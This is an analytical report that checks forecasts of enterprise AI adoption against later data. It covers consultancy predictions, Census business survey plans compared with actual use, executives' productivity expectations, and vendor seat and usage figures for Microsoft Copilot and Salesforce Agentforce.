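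Even a correct abandonment rate is weak evidence about diffusion, because a company that tests ten ideas and keeps five has still adopted AI. It would therefore be a mistake to cut an adoption forecast by 50 percent because of Gartner's figure. The adoption rate in McKinsey's surveys rose by ten percentage points between the second 2024 survey and 2025, while companies were supposedly dropping half of their projects.

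Gartner (2025) made a similar forecast about agents in June 2025, predicting that companies would cancel over 40 percent of "agentic AI" projects by the end of 2027. The press release cites a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, of whom 19 percent reported significant investment in agents and 42 percent reported conservative investment. The poll measured spending, so it is not evidence of how many projects companies will cancel.

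The deadline is still a year away, but the forecast's wording doesn't specify which projects count. If 100 projects were under way in June 2025 and companies cancel 50 of them by the deadline, the forecast is right for those original projects (50 percent). If companies also start 300 new projects and cancel 60 of those, the forecast is wrong for all projects (110 out of 400, or 27.5 percent). Newer projects have had less time to fail, so faster adoption of agents will tend to lower the cancellation rate across all projects.

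It's also unclear what counts as an agent project. In the same press release, Gartner complained of "agent washing", the relabelling of chatbots and other existing products as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were real. If relabelled chatbots count, much of the forecast is about products that aren't agents. A fair test of the forecast would start from a list of projects that were running in June 2025 and met a stated definition of an agent. It would also need a rule for how to count companies that replace one vendor's agent with another's.

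Forecasts of mass cancellation and of rapid growth can both be right. *Agentic AI Governance Gaps Risk $206.5B in Spend* (Blake, 2026) cites the cancellation forecast alongside another from Gartner that spending on agents will grow by 139 percent in 2026.

### Agents in business software by the end of 2026

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40 percent of enterprise applications would have task-specific AI agents by the end of 2026. Gupta and Kumar used this forecast to help set the slope in their model. Further down the same press release, Gartner changed the wording to "up to 40%", which a result of 10 percent would also satisfy.

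Two months earlier, in the press release on cancellations, Gartner had forecast that 33 percent of enterprise applications would include agentic AI by 2028. The same analyst, Anushree Verma, commented on both forecasts. If the two terms mean the same thing, Gartner was forecasting a fall from 40 percent in 2026 to 33 percent in 2028. Neither press release explains how the terms differ, if they do.

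Gartner distinguishes assistants, which depend on human input, from agents, which can complete complex tasks from start to finish. It expected most enterprise applications to have an assistant by the end of 2025. In practice, vendors choose which word to use, and stricter definitions produce lower figures. In a survey of 360 IT application leaders in May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) found that only 15 percent were considering, piloting or deploying agents that need no human oversight.

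With less than a month left before the forecast's deadline, no one seems to have published a count of applications with agents. Someone could make one by drawing up a fixed list of business applications and checking whether each can finish a stated multi-step task unaided. They would have to decide whether a niche tool counts as much as an office suite with millions of users. Even if the forecast clearly came true, that would only show that vendors had shipped a feature, not that customers had switched it on, so the forecast is a poor guide to how fast companies or jobs are changing.

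### The 95 percent failure figure

The best-known pessimistic figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). That August, news outlets ran headlines saying that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the result contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq. He also calls the study "incredibly weak" and says the headline misdescribes it.

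The evidence for the 95 percent figure is thin. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) objects that the figure appears in a single sentence, with no data to show where it came from. NANDA's researchers refer to 52 interviews and hundreds of other data points, but disclose little about whom they interviewed or how they collected the rest. If the figure did come from the interviews, the successful 5 percent would be two or three organisations. Even if the sample had been random, which it wasn't, three successes out of 52 would be compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 1 to 16 percent.

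The definition of success was demanding. The trade news site BigDATAwire points out that the researchers counted a pilot as a failure if it didn't bring sustained profit gains, even when it had other benefits. A tool that saves each employee an hour a week but leaves profits unchanged would count as a failure. A pilot less than a year old may also be too new to show profits.

In the same study, about 67 percent of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33 percent of those built internally. Whatever the mix, roughly a third or more of all projects reached deployment, so the popular reading of the 95 percent figure as the share that never got into use can't be right.

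Some of the study may still be right despite these objections. Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) describes NANDA's main explanation as a "learning gap", meaning that organisations didn't know how to use the tools or redesign work around them. That explanation doesn't depend on the 95 percent figure, and it fits with Deloitte's finding that 84 percent of companies hadn't redesigned jobs around AI.

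Optimistic claims about returns have the same weakness. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, contrasts NANDA's figure with a Wharton business school report, published ten weeks later, in which 75 percent of enterprises already had positive returns. The two may not conflict, since reporting some positive return is far easier than showing a sustained gain in profit.

The newest figures are just as far apart. In *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, Moore (October 2026) reported that 3 percent of organisations said they had met their productivity and savings goals. A company that aimed to save 30 percent and saved 20 would not be among them. Blake cites an index by the consultancy BCG in which nearly half of companies get meaningful value from AI, up from roughly 5 percent in 2025. This nearly tenfold rise in a year seems more likely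 to reflect a change in definition than a change in companies, particularly as the share of McKinsey's respondents who saw any effect on earnings hardly moved.

To replace the 95 percent with a usable figure, researchers would need to list pilots when they start, then check after a year or two which are still in use and how the teams compare with similar teams without the tool.

### The scorecard

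"Untestable" below means that a forecast is worded too vaguely to be proved wrong, or that nobody collected the data needed to check it.

| Claim | Wording | Population | Horizon | Later outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, December 2018 | 20% "planning to roll out AI across their business this year" | About 1,000 executives at US companies investigating or implementing AI | End of 2019 | No follow-up of the same companies | Untestable, probably missed |
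| PwC, for 2020 | 4% "planning to roll out AI enterprise-wide in 2020" | 1,062 executives at similar companies | End of 2020 | No follow-up | Untestable |
| McKinsey, December 2022 | "we appear to have reached a plateau" | Organisations of 1,492 respondents worldwide | None | 78% in 2024, up from 50% | Untestable; missed if read as a two-year forecast |
| Gartner, July 2024 | "At least 30%" of generative AI projects abandoned after proof of concept | All such projects, undefined | End of 2025 | At least 50%, according to Gartner | Met, on Gartner's own count |
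| Gartner, June 2025 | "Over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled" | All such projects, undefined | End of 2027 | Not yet due | Untestable until someone fixes the list of projects |
| Gartner, August 2025 | "Forty percent", also "up to 40%", of enterprise applications with task-specific agents | All enterprise applications, undefined | End of 2026 | No published count | Untestable |
| NANDA, August 2025 | In headlines, "95% of AI pilots fail" | 52 interviews and other data | None | At least a third reached deployment in the same study | Untestable; false if "fail" means never deployed |
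| Deloitte, January 2026 | 54% "expect to reach that level in the next three to six months" | 3,235 leaders involved in AI initiatives | March 2026 | Lower figures in related surveys | Untestable so far, probably missed |

### Wrong level, wrong timing or too loose to be wrong

These claims need different corrections. If Gartner's later count is right, its 30 percent was too low and should be raised. The plans reported by PwC and Deloitte look more like errors of timing. Companies did deploy more AI, but later than they expected, so the forecast needs a later date. The claim of "up to 40%" of applications can't be corrected, because it never ruled anything out. It's better to leave it out of a model than to shrink it by some factor and treat the result as data.

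Level and timing are hard to tell apart at first. Suppose that a forecast puts adoption at 40 percent on some date and the true figure turns out to be 20. Perhaps adoption will always be half of what the forecaster expected. Or perhaps it's on the expected curve but late. With a logistic curve, a ceiling of 100 percent and the slope of 0.85 that Gupta and Kumar used, the delay would be

[ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.2/0.8)] / 0.85 ≈ 1.15 years,

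or about 14 months. A second measurement helps. Fourteen months after the first, adoption would be 40 percent if it was merely late, and 32 percent if it was on a curve half as high. A survey with an error of two or three points could just about distinguish these, provided that nobody changed the question in between.

The scorecard can't provide a hit rate for the industry. It has one success and two probable misses, and even in a random sample, one success in three would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. This sample isn't random, because claims become well known by being dramatic, and it leaves out dull forecasts that turned out about right. The forecasts also aren't independent, since five of the eight come from PwC and Gartner and several depend on the same surge in generative AI after 2022.

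It also cannot show whether consultancies lean towards optimism or pessimism, because that depends on which claims someone chose to include. A better reference class would include every dated percentage that a firm published about AI in a given year, with the scoring rules fixed before anyone looked up the outcomes.

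## How firms' own plans to use AI compared with later use

PwC never went back to the companies whose rollout plans it reported, so nobody knows how many carried them out. In the BTOS, firms report both whether they use AI now and whether they expect to use it in the next six months, so each round of plans can be checked against use reported half a year later. Highfill and Samuels compared expected with actual use for 2023 to 2026 in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). They found that adoption first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently at about the expected rate.

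The average error was within 2 percentage points, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, a summary of the paper. An error of 2 points equals half of actual use when 4 percent of firms use AI, but only a tenth when 20 percent do.

### Six-month plans and their outcomes

The method compares the share of firms that expect to use AI within six months with the share that report using it six months later. This compares totals, not individual firms. Suppose 18 of 100 firms use AI and another 4 plan to start. If 2 of those 4 don't start but 2 firms with no plan do, the total matches the forecast of 22 even though half the new plans failed. Accurate totals are therefore weak evidence that any particular company will do what it has announced.

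Most firms that expect to use AI already use it. In this example, only 4 of the 22 expect to start using it. The share of planned growth that happened is therefore a harder test of firms' plans than the gap between expected and actual levels of use.

Firms' early plans overstated how fast AI use would grow. In the third quarter of 2023, according to TechInformed, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25 percent in six months. It grew by 14 percent, at most 56 percent of the expected growth. In the fourth quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026.

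The 2023 growth rates are hard to reconcile with the levels published at the time, though Highfill and Samuels may have averaged the answers differently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023) put planned use at 6.5 percent, which would have been a 71 percent increase from 3.8 percent. Use had risen 42 percent, to 5.4 percent, by the end of February 2024. The published levels imply that firms achieved 59 percent of the growth they had planned, so "a bit over half" holds for both sets of figures.

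The published levels also allow a longer comparison. The first three rows use the old question, about producing goods or services, and the last two use the broader one, about any business function.

| Plans made | Using AI then | Planned for six months later | Actual use | Share of planned growth achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 59% |
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | About a quarter |
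| Start of 2025 | No matching figure | About 9% | About 9% | Nearly all |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% | 22% | 21% | About four-fifths |
| Early April 2026 | 19.8% | At most about 23% | 24.6% | About 150% or more |

Firms' plans from February 2024 come from Manchester Ink Link's *NH businesses lag when it comes to AI use, expectations*, a local news report on a Census study. The later rate of use, about 5.7 percent in autumn 2024, is inferred from a Federal Reserve (2026) note, which reports that adoption grew by 3.9 points, or 68 percent, in the year before the survey question changed. The same note gives firms' plans from the start of 2025 and reports that they had met them by the end of June.

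In the next row, planned use comes from Bonney and colleagues, and later use is the average of Kent Applied's six readings from mid-May to late July 2026. The last row has only an upper limit for planned use, because the Census Bureau gives a range of 20 to 23 percent for all its surveys from December to early May.

The firms surveyed in autumn 2023 were wrong mainly about timing. They expected AI use to reach 6.5 percent within six months, but it took between 12 and 20 months. Use was still below that level a year after the survey and had passed it by June 2025.

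Highfill and Samuels found that firms slightly underestimated their late 2025 use, while the table shows a slight overestimate. Both gaps are about one percentage point, so plans were close to later use, but it is uncertain whether they were too low or too high. The spring 2026 plans came due after the working paper was published in July, and use exceeded them by 1.5 percentage points or more, so the period of close agreement may already be over.

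Firms' plans also pointed to one acceleration in AI use before it happened. Goldschlag points out that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still on its old trend. Use then accelerated at the start of 2025. One case is limited evidence, but someone extrapolating from past use alone would have missed the acceleration.

### How large an error of two points is

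A forecast that is 2 percentage points too high overstates use by half if 4 percent of firms use AI, but by only a tenth if 20 percent do. The same error equals about ten months of growth from 4 percent but only three months from 20 percent, assuming a ceiling of 100 percent and the slope of about 0.5 per year that fits the current Census question.

A forecaster could also assume that AI use will stay the same. For the first two rows of the table, that assumption is off by 1.6 and 0.3 points, and the plans are off by 1.1 and 0.9. The average error is about one point for each method, so the plans did not improve forecasts of the level of use. They were useful for late 2025, when adoption was moving quickly, missing by about 0.9 points compared with 3.1 for assuming no change.

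Highfill and Samuels describe the overall pattern as a learning curve, and the BEA's summary adds that confirming it will require a longer data series. Firms may well have become better at judging what they could do with AI, but the survey question also changed.

### What the change of wording does to the comparison

The new wording of November 2025 nearly doubled reported use, and TechInformed reports that answers under the two wordings can't be compared directly. A plan from the summer of 2025 therefore can't be checked against an answer from the following winter. By January, about 18 percent of firms reported using AI in some business function. If 12 percent had planned in July to use it in producing goods or services, firms would appear to have exceeded their plans by half. The change in wording leaves a gap of about six months in the record, covering plans made from roughly May to November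 2025.

The change in the question's wording also makes it harder to attribute closer agreement between plans and use to learning. The old question left some respondents unsure what counted as using AI, so a firm could have introduced AI as planned and still answered "no" six months later because someone else filled in the form. The broader question makes this less likely, so agreement could improve even if nobody had learned anything. The main evidence against this explanation is that firms had already met their plans in the first half of 2025, under the old wording.

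The switch to "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 could create a similar problem for plans made from late April onwards.

### Industries and firm sizes

The accuracy of firms' plans varied greatly between industries, according to the BEA's summary. TechInformed reports that firms in finance and professional services underestimated how much their AI use would grow between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Use was already high in both sectors, and firms there planned only modest growth, of about 3 points according to Goldschlag. Firms in education, wholesale trade and manufacturing planned growth of 5 to 6 points.

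Some of the variation must be noise, because sector estimates of both planned and current use have standard errors of 1 to 3 points. If both standard errors are 2 points, a sector whose firms predicted their use perfectly would still appear to miss by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time. Averaging six surveys reduces that margin to a little over 1 point, so quarterly figures are much more reliable than a pair of single surveys. This may be why the Census Bureau found no statistically significant change in finance between December and May, even though Highfill and Samuels found more growth than firms had planned.

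In sectors where few firms use AI, the error in firms' plans can be small even if none of the new plans come true. In late 2023, 1.2 percent of businesses in accommodation and food services used AI and 2.3 percent planned to. If none of the new plans had come true, the error would have been 1.1 percentage points, smaller than the average error the BEA reports.

The national figures are also a poor guide to large firms, which employ more than half of the workers. According to ITIF's *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025), a post from a technology policy think tank, 16 percent of large firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI in production within six months. In Willison's chart, AI use among firms with 250 or more employees peaked at about 14 percent that July. The chart shows six-survey averages, so the real shortfall may have been smaller. Still, large firms apparently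 fell short of their plans in this period, while firms as a whole met theirs.

### Why early adopters' motives say little about results

Highfill and Samuels also tested whether firms got what they wanted from AI. In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the Census Bureau asked adopters why they had used AI between 2016 and 2018. The most common reasons were to improve the quality or reliability of processes, upgrade outdated processes, automate tasks and expand the range of goods or services. Highfill and Samuels then used later data on output, inputs and productivity to compare industries where each motive was relatively common with those where it was rarer.

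The clearest link was that industries where firms had a relatively strong motive to expand goods or services later had faster growth in labour productivity and in total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined). Surprisingly, labour's contribution to output growth didn't fall by a statistically significant amount in industries where firms had wanted to automate tasks, though these industries did use more capital and fewer bought-in services. Use cases for AI were also associated with more intensive research and development, which Highfill and Samuels think could mean firms are still preparing larger changes.

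This design would probably show only a weak link even if many firms had achieved their aims. In McElheran's data for 2017, firms using AI employed about 18 percent of the workforce. If all of them had wanted to automate, and each had cut its labour by 10 percent, total labour would have fallen by about 1.8 percent. A change of that size, spread over several years that included a pandemic, is hard to detect in industry totals. Only some adopters wanted to automate, so the real effect would have been smaller.

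More detailed data seem to help reveal a link between AI use and output growth. In *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, Makridis, Highfill and Samuels split industries by state and found stronger output growth after 2020 where more workers reported using AI. They didn't find that pattern in BTOS data split only by industry. The extra detail may not explain the difference, because the BTOS data come from firms rather than workers. They also call their estimates descriptive rather than causal.

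A survey of nearly 750 US financial executives, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), gives some independent support for the result on new products. Productivity gains from AI tended to be larger at firms that had invested in it to develop products or reach customers. But the same executives reported both the motive and the gain, which makes a link easier to find. For forecasters, a company's statement that it is adopting AI to cut staff is poor evidence that its industry will employ fewer people.

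### Executives' forecasts for the next three years

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries, about nine in ten of whom had seen no effect of AI on jobs or productivity so far. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. The US executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25 percent.

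These forecasts are roughly consistent with each other. If output rises by 0.8 percent and employment falls by 0.7 percent, output per worker rises by 1.5 percent, close to the 1.4 percent forecast. That gain is moderate, at less than half a percent a year over three years. Wider adoption can't account for much of it, because the executives expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69 to 75 percent. If the average effect at each firm using AI stayed the same, the total effect would grow by about 9 percent, and it has been almost zero so far. The forecast therefore depends on firms using AI much more intensively, or on past use starting to raise productivity.

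By early 2026, few firms reported that AI had changed their total employment. The Census Bureau has twice asked firms about this effect over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 94.6 percent answered "no change" in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7 percent two years later. Both times, the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Adoption had grown a great deal between the two surveys, even allowing for the change in survey wording. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper completed mostly in June, likewise found small effects on the labour market and on productivity.

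Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are still the right people to ask, because they know their own firms and no other group has that knowledge across the whole economy. A survey by Baslandze and colleagues offers some support, since financial executives' year-ahead forecasts of sales, prices, costs and wages closely matched what later happened at their firms. But companies have budgeted for wages and sales for decades and have little practice at forecasting the effects of AI.

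Executives don't seem to agree even on what AI has already done. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, they reported an average productivity gain from AI of 1.8 percent in 2025 alone. If only 11 percent of firms had seen any effect, as Yotzov and colleagues found, those firms would have needed an average gain of about 16 percent to produce that figure. The samples differ, but the definition of productivity probably matters more. Yotzov and colleagues defined it as sales per employee. When Baslandze and colleagues calculated gains from the changes in revenue and employment that executives attributed to AI, they got only about 0.8 percent in high-skill services, including finance, and 0.4 percent elsewhere. They think the extra revenue will probably come later. Executives may also be counting saved time that never turns into sales.

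Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to US workers, who instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. The three-year forecasts can't be checked until around the end of 2028. The financial executives' forecast can be checked sooner, since they expected their average productivity gain to rise from 1.8 percent in 2025 to 3.0 percent in 2026.

### When stated plans predict behaviour

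Market researchers were studying the gap between intentions and purchases long before AI. In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability* (1966), the economist F. Thomas Juster explained why yes-or-no questions predict purchases poorly. People answer "yes" only if a purchase seems likely enough, so "no" covers everything from "never" to "perhaps", and many people who answer "no" later buy. Juster got better predictions by asking households to rate their chances of buying on a scale from 0 to 10.

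The Census question about future AI use has the same weakness, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't capture the chance that a firm will use AI when it doesn't expect to. Suppose that 200 firms out of 1,000 expect to use AI and all of them do. If each of the other 800 has a 5 percent chance of using it anyway, about 40 more will, and the rate will be 24 percent instead of the planned 20. When tools get better or cheaper, that chance rises for a very large group of firms. This could explain how use overtook plans in 2026 even if no firm misjudged its own intentions by much. Asking firms how likely they are to use AI would capture some of this.

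*When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?* (Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta, 2007) compared results from many earlier studies. Intentions predicted purchases better over short horizons than long ones, for existing products than for new ones, and for specific brands than for whole categories. They were also better at predicting whether people would try a product than at predicting total sales.

Six-month plans to use AI meet two of these conditions, because the horizon is short and a single use counts. AI has also become more familiar since 2023, which is consistent with the improvement in accuracy. But "AI" is a very broad category. An announcement that a company will give 50,000 staff a named assistant is more specific, but it concerns how many staff will get the tool rather than whether the company will try it, and it often covers a longer period.

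Asking about a plan can change behaviour. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, found that households were more likely to buy a car or a computer after being asked whether they intended to. Firms in the BTOS answer the AI questions several times a year. Any effect is probably small, but it would make these firms slightly less typical of firms outside the survey.

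### How much weight to give a plan

When about a fifth of firms or more already use AI, the share planning to use it in six months is a good central forecast of the national rate at that time. A range of 2 percentage points either side would cover the late-2025 result and perhaps the spring 2026 one. If growth has recently been speeding up, more of the range should be above the planned figure than below it.

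When only a few percent of firms use a technology, as with AI in 2023, it's safer to count on about half of the planned growth. If 2 percent of firms in an industry use a new kind of agent and 5 percent plan to be using it in six months, the forecast for that date is 3.5 percent. The rest of the growth may well come later, as it did after 2023. Half is a rough figure, since actual growth was 59 percent of planned growth in one of the two early rounds and about a quarter in the other.

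A forecast for a single industry should average firms' plans over a quarter and allow a wider range than a national forecast. In finance and professional services, recent plans were below later use, so adjusting them down would have made the forecast worse. Large firms' plans matter most in employment-weighted forecasts, and in the only clear comparison for large firms, use fell short of plans.

Nobody has yet compared AI plans with outcomes over three years. The executives' forecasts are useful for the direction of change and as a rough guide to its size, but a model shouldn't treat 1.4 percent as a measurement. Plans to use AI deserve more weight than predictions of its effects, because a firm has more control over whether it starts using a tool than over whether the tool raises its sales.

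## What vendors' customer, seat and usage figures show

Surveys are limited to what their respondents know. Vendors have better records of how many licences they have sold, how many people signed in on a given day and what each customer paid, but they choose which of these numbers to publish. Microsoft did not disclose how many licences it had sold for its Copilot assistant until almost two years after it advertised how many of America's largest companies used it.

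### Seven kinds of figure

The table ranks common vendor figures by how closely they reflect real use, from least to most. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes.

| Figure | What it establishes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Customer logos | The named organisations have some arrangement with the vendor | The size and stage of each deployment |
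| Share of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) | Somebody at each of these companies has the product | A company with ten users counts as much as one with 100,000 |
| Deals signed | Customers have agreed terms | Unpaid deals, and deployments that never started |
| Paid seats | Customers pay for a certain number of users | Unused seats, price discounts, seats that came in a bundle |
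| Active users | People opened the product in some period | Very light use, and the mix of free and paid users |
| Actions or tokens | The product did some work | How few people or automated processes caused it, and whether the work was useful |
| Consumption billed | Customers paid for work that the product did | Price changes, charges that are on by default, use covered by a flat fee |

Active users are a better figure than tokens or bills for forecasting an adoption rate, because one employee who leaves an AI agent running overnight can use more tokens than a hundred colleagues who ask it one question each. Tokens and bills are better for estimating how intensively people use AI. None of the seven figures shows that a company has reorganised anyone's work.

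"Users" can also be a loose category. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) reported over 26 million users of GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant. Three months later, Microsoft (2026) reported 4.7 million paid subscribers, fewer than one for every five users.

The wording of a vendor's claim about a named customer can show whether staff already have the product. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported that the accounting firm EY had "deployed" a suite containing Copilot to 400,000 employees, that NHS England "is rolling out" Copilot to 505,000 staff and that the bank HSBC had "committed to" 200,000 seats. Of the three, only EY's staff clearly had the product already.

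### Microsoft 365 Copilot from 2024 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid addition to Microsoft's office software, with a list price of $30 per user per month, and has been available to business customers since November 2023. In January 2024, chief executive Satya Nadella described adoption as "much faster" than for E3 and E5, two of the company's existing business suites (CRN, *Microsoft CEO Nadella*). Microsoft announced in April 2024 that nearly 60 percent of the Fortune 500 used Copilot (Microsoft, 2024), and Nadella claimed that businesses were adopting it "faster than any suite we have sold in the past" (Jones, 2024, *Satya Nadella says Microsoft's AI payoff hinges on other companies*). By October 2025, more than 90 percent of the Fortune 500 used it.

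None of these claims came with a total number of seats. Microsoft first gave one in January 2026.

| Earnings call | What Microsoft disclosed | Share of commercial Microsoft 365 seats |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 use Copilot | Unknown |
| October 2025 | More than 90% of the Fortune 500 use it | Unknown |
| January 2026 | 15 million paid seats | 3.3% |
| April 2026 | Over 20 million | About 4.4% |
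| July 2026 | Over 30 million | About 6.5% |
| October 2026 | No seat figure | Unknown |

The January percentage is 15 million divided by the 450 million commercial seats that Microsoft reported on the same call. The later percentages allow for growth in that total, which had reached 470 million by October, according to *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026). The 15 million excludes consumer subscriptions and office workers who use only the free Copilot Chat, as *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026) points out. Microsoft said Chat had "multiples more" business users than there were paid seats, so paid seats understate access to some form of Copilot.

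The January figure showed that the earlier claims were a poor measure of adoption among Microsoft's business users. Treating 90 percent as their adoption rate would have overstated it by a factor of about 27. Microsoft's claim could still have been true, since a company needs only a few seats to count, and the Fortune 500 may well have had more seats per employee than smaller customers.

But a forecaster who kept dividing the share of the Fortune 500 by 27 would soon have underestimated adoption. That share can't exceed 100 percent, so the estimated adoption rate could never exceed 3.7 percent, or about 17 million seats. Copilot passed 17 million seats by April and had nearly twice as many by July.

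Simple extrapolation from the January figure would also have been too low. Copilot had taken 26 months to reach 15 million seats, and the same average pace would have added only 3.5 million by the end of June. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) read Microsoft's January remarks as meaning that seats had grown by 160 percent in a year. Continuing at that rate would have given about 24 million. (Microsoft's wording was that "seat adds" were up over 160 percent, which could instead mean that it sold more new seats than in the same quarter a year earlier.)

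Large customers probably accounted for much of the acceleration. On the April call, Microsoft (2026) reported that the consultancy Accenture had over 740,000 seats. In the year to July, the number of customers with more than 50,000 seats grew more than sevenfold. In January 2024, Nadella had compared Copilot to the personal computer, which went to a few employees before becoming standard issue. The comparison described what happened fairly well, but it included no dates or numbers that a forecaster could use.

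Some of the largest buyers are consultancies and IT services firms, which may have their own reasons to advertise AI use, but they account for little of the total. Microsoft's figures are roughly 740,000 seats for Accenture, 400,000 for EY, 200,000 for PwC and, as of June, 100,000 each for Infosys, TCS and Wipro. Even if all 276,000 people at KPMG also have a seat, these firms would have about 1.9 million seats, or roughly 6 percent of the 30 million total.

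### The missing number in October 2026

On the October call, an analyst asked whether Microsoft had disclosed its Copilot numbers. According to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief financial officer Amy Hood replied that the company had not given an update and had instead talked about "momentum in revenue and usage". Daily users rose nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year. Nadella also said that Volkswagen planned to deploy Copilot to more than 330,000 employees.

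The omission could mean that seat growth had slowed, or that Microsoft now wants investors to watch consumption. There is some evidence for each. Hood reported weaker sales of E3 and of products sold outside the suites, but also faster growth in Copilot revenue than in the previous quarter. That revenue includes the coding and security versions, so its growth doesn't show which explanation is right. The growth in daily users doesn't either, because Microsoft had just merged its consumer and business Copilots into one product and gave no number of users. A reasonable forecast would keep 30 million as the last known level and use a wider range for later dates, mostly above it.

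### Discounts, bundles and unused seats

In April 2026, *Microsoft's Q3 FY26 Take-Aways* (Foley, 2026) reported that many customers were paying 20 to 40 percent less than the list price. At full price, 15 million seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year. If every customer had a discount in that range, they would bring in $3.2 to $4.3 billion. Discounted seats still count towards the total, and lower prices help products spread, but the discounts make the seat count weaker evidence of what Copilot is worth to customers, who might not renew at full price.

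Bundling is harder to correct for. In spring 2026 Microsoft launched E7, a suite that combines Copilot with E5, identity management and a tool for controlling AI agents. Customers bought "millions" of E7 seats in two months, in the same quarter that Copilot gained about 10 million seats. If three million of the new Copilot seats came with E7, the bundle would account for 30 percent of the growth. Some of those customers would have bought Copilot anyway, but others may have mainly wanted the security features and got Copilot for every employee as part of the suite.

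The biggest gap in vendors' figures is active use. Microsoft reported the share of licence holders who were active at a few showcase customers, but on its calls it mostly gave growth rates and comparisons for overall use. It defines "high usage" as more than 80 percent of a customer's users being active in a month. In July it said average weekly engagement was "on par with Outlook and Teams". *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats* (Law, 2026) takes this as a sign that Copilot has become a habit. That would follow only if the average includes people who have a seat but never open the product.

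Growth rates can still put an upper limit on past use. Daily active users of Microsoft 365 Copilot grew tenfold in the year to January 2026. Suppose that all of them had paid seats, and that seats grew by 160 percent over the same year, from about 5.8 million to 15 million. Even if every seat was in daily use by January 2026, there were at most 1.5 million daily users a year earlier, or 26 percent of the seats at that time. The true share was probably much lower. A forecaster in early 2025 would therefore have been right to discount the seat numbers as well, had Microsoft published them.

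Counts of actions need the same care. In October 2025, Microsoft reported 16 billion Copilot interactions audited by Purview, its compliance tool. It then reported 24 billion "this quarter" in January and 35 billion "to date" in April. These can't all be right, because the first two figures add up to 40 billion, more than the April total. The January figure was almost certainly a running total, which would mean about 8 billion interactions in the quarter.

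Dividing 24 billion interactions over 13 weeks by 15 million seats gives 123 per seat per week, while 8 billion gives 41. Even 41 is well above the 23 weekly actions per user at Wipro, one of Microsoft's showcase customers. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros notes that Purview records all Copilot interactions. Many of them may therefore come from people without a paid seat.

### Salesforce Agentforce

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers Agentforce, a product for building AI agents that do work such as answering customers. By December 2025, according to CRN Asia's *Salesforce Q3 earnings*, it had closed more than 18,500 Agentforce deals since launch. More than 9,500 of these were paid, so counting every deal as a paying customer would have nearly doubled the true number.

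As with Copilot, that correction could have gone out of date quickly. Paid deals had risen by 50 percent in one quarter, and at that pace they would have passed 18,500 in less than two more quarters. Accounts in production rose even faster, by 70 percent, which suggests that customers were starting to use what they had bought. However, the growth rate alone doesn't show how many accounts were in production.

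The average paid deal was small. Agentforce had annual recurring revenue of just over $500 million, or about $53,000 a year per paid deal, roughly the list price of 150 Copilot seats. More than 300 customers expanded their use of Salesforce's AI products that quarter, up from about three customers two quarters earlier. Expansions are better evidence than new deals because these customers had already tried the products, but 300 is equivalent to only about 3 percent of the 9,500 paid deals.

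Salesforce (2025) reported in the headline of its results that Agentforce had passed 3.2 trillion tokens. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that over 250 customers of Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, were each on track to process more than a trillion tokens that year. All Agentforce customers together had therefore used about as many tokens as three or four large Foundry customers would in a year. Trillions of tokens can reflect fairly modest use, though this doesn't show that Agentforce was unhelpful, since customer service may need fewer tokens than other work.

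### What usage-based billing reveals

A seat costs the same whether its user opens the product once a month or works with it all day. When customers pay by use, the bill rises with the amount of work, including work by agents that have no seat. The bill also falls soon after people stop using the product, while the number of paid seats may not fall until the contract comes up for renewal. A customer who keeps paying for additional tasks presumably thinks they are worth the price.

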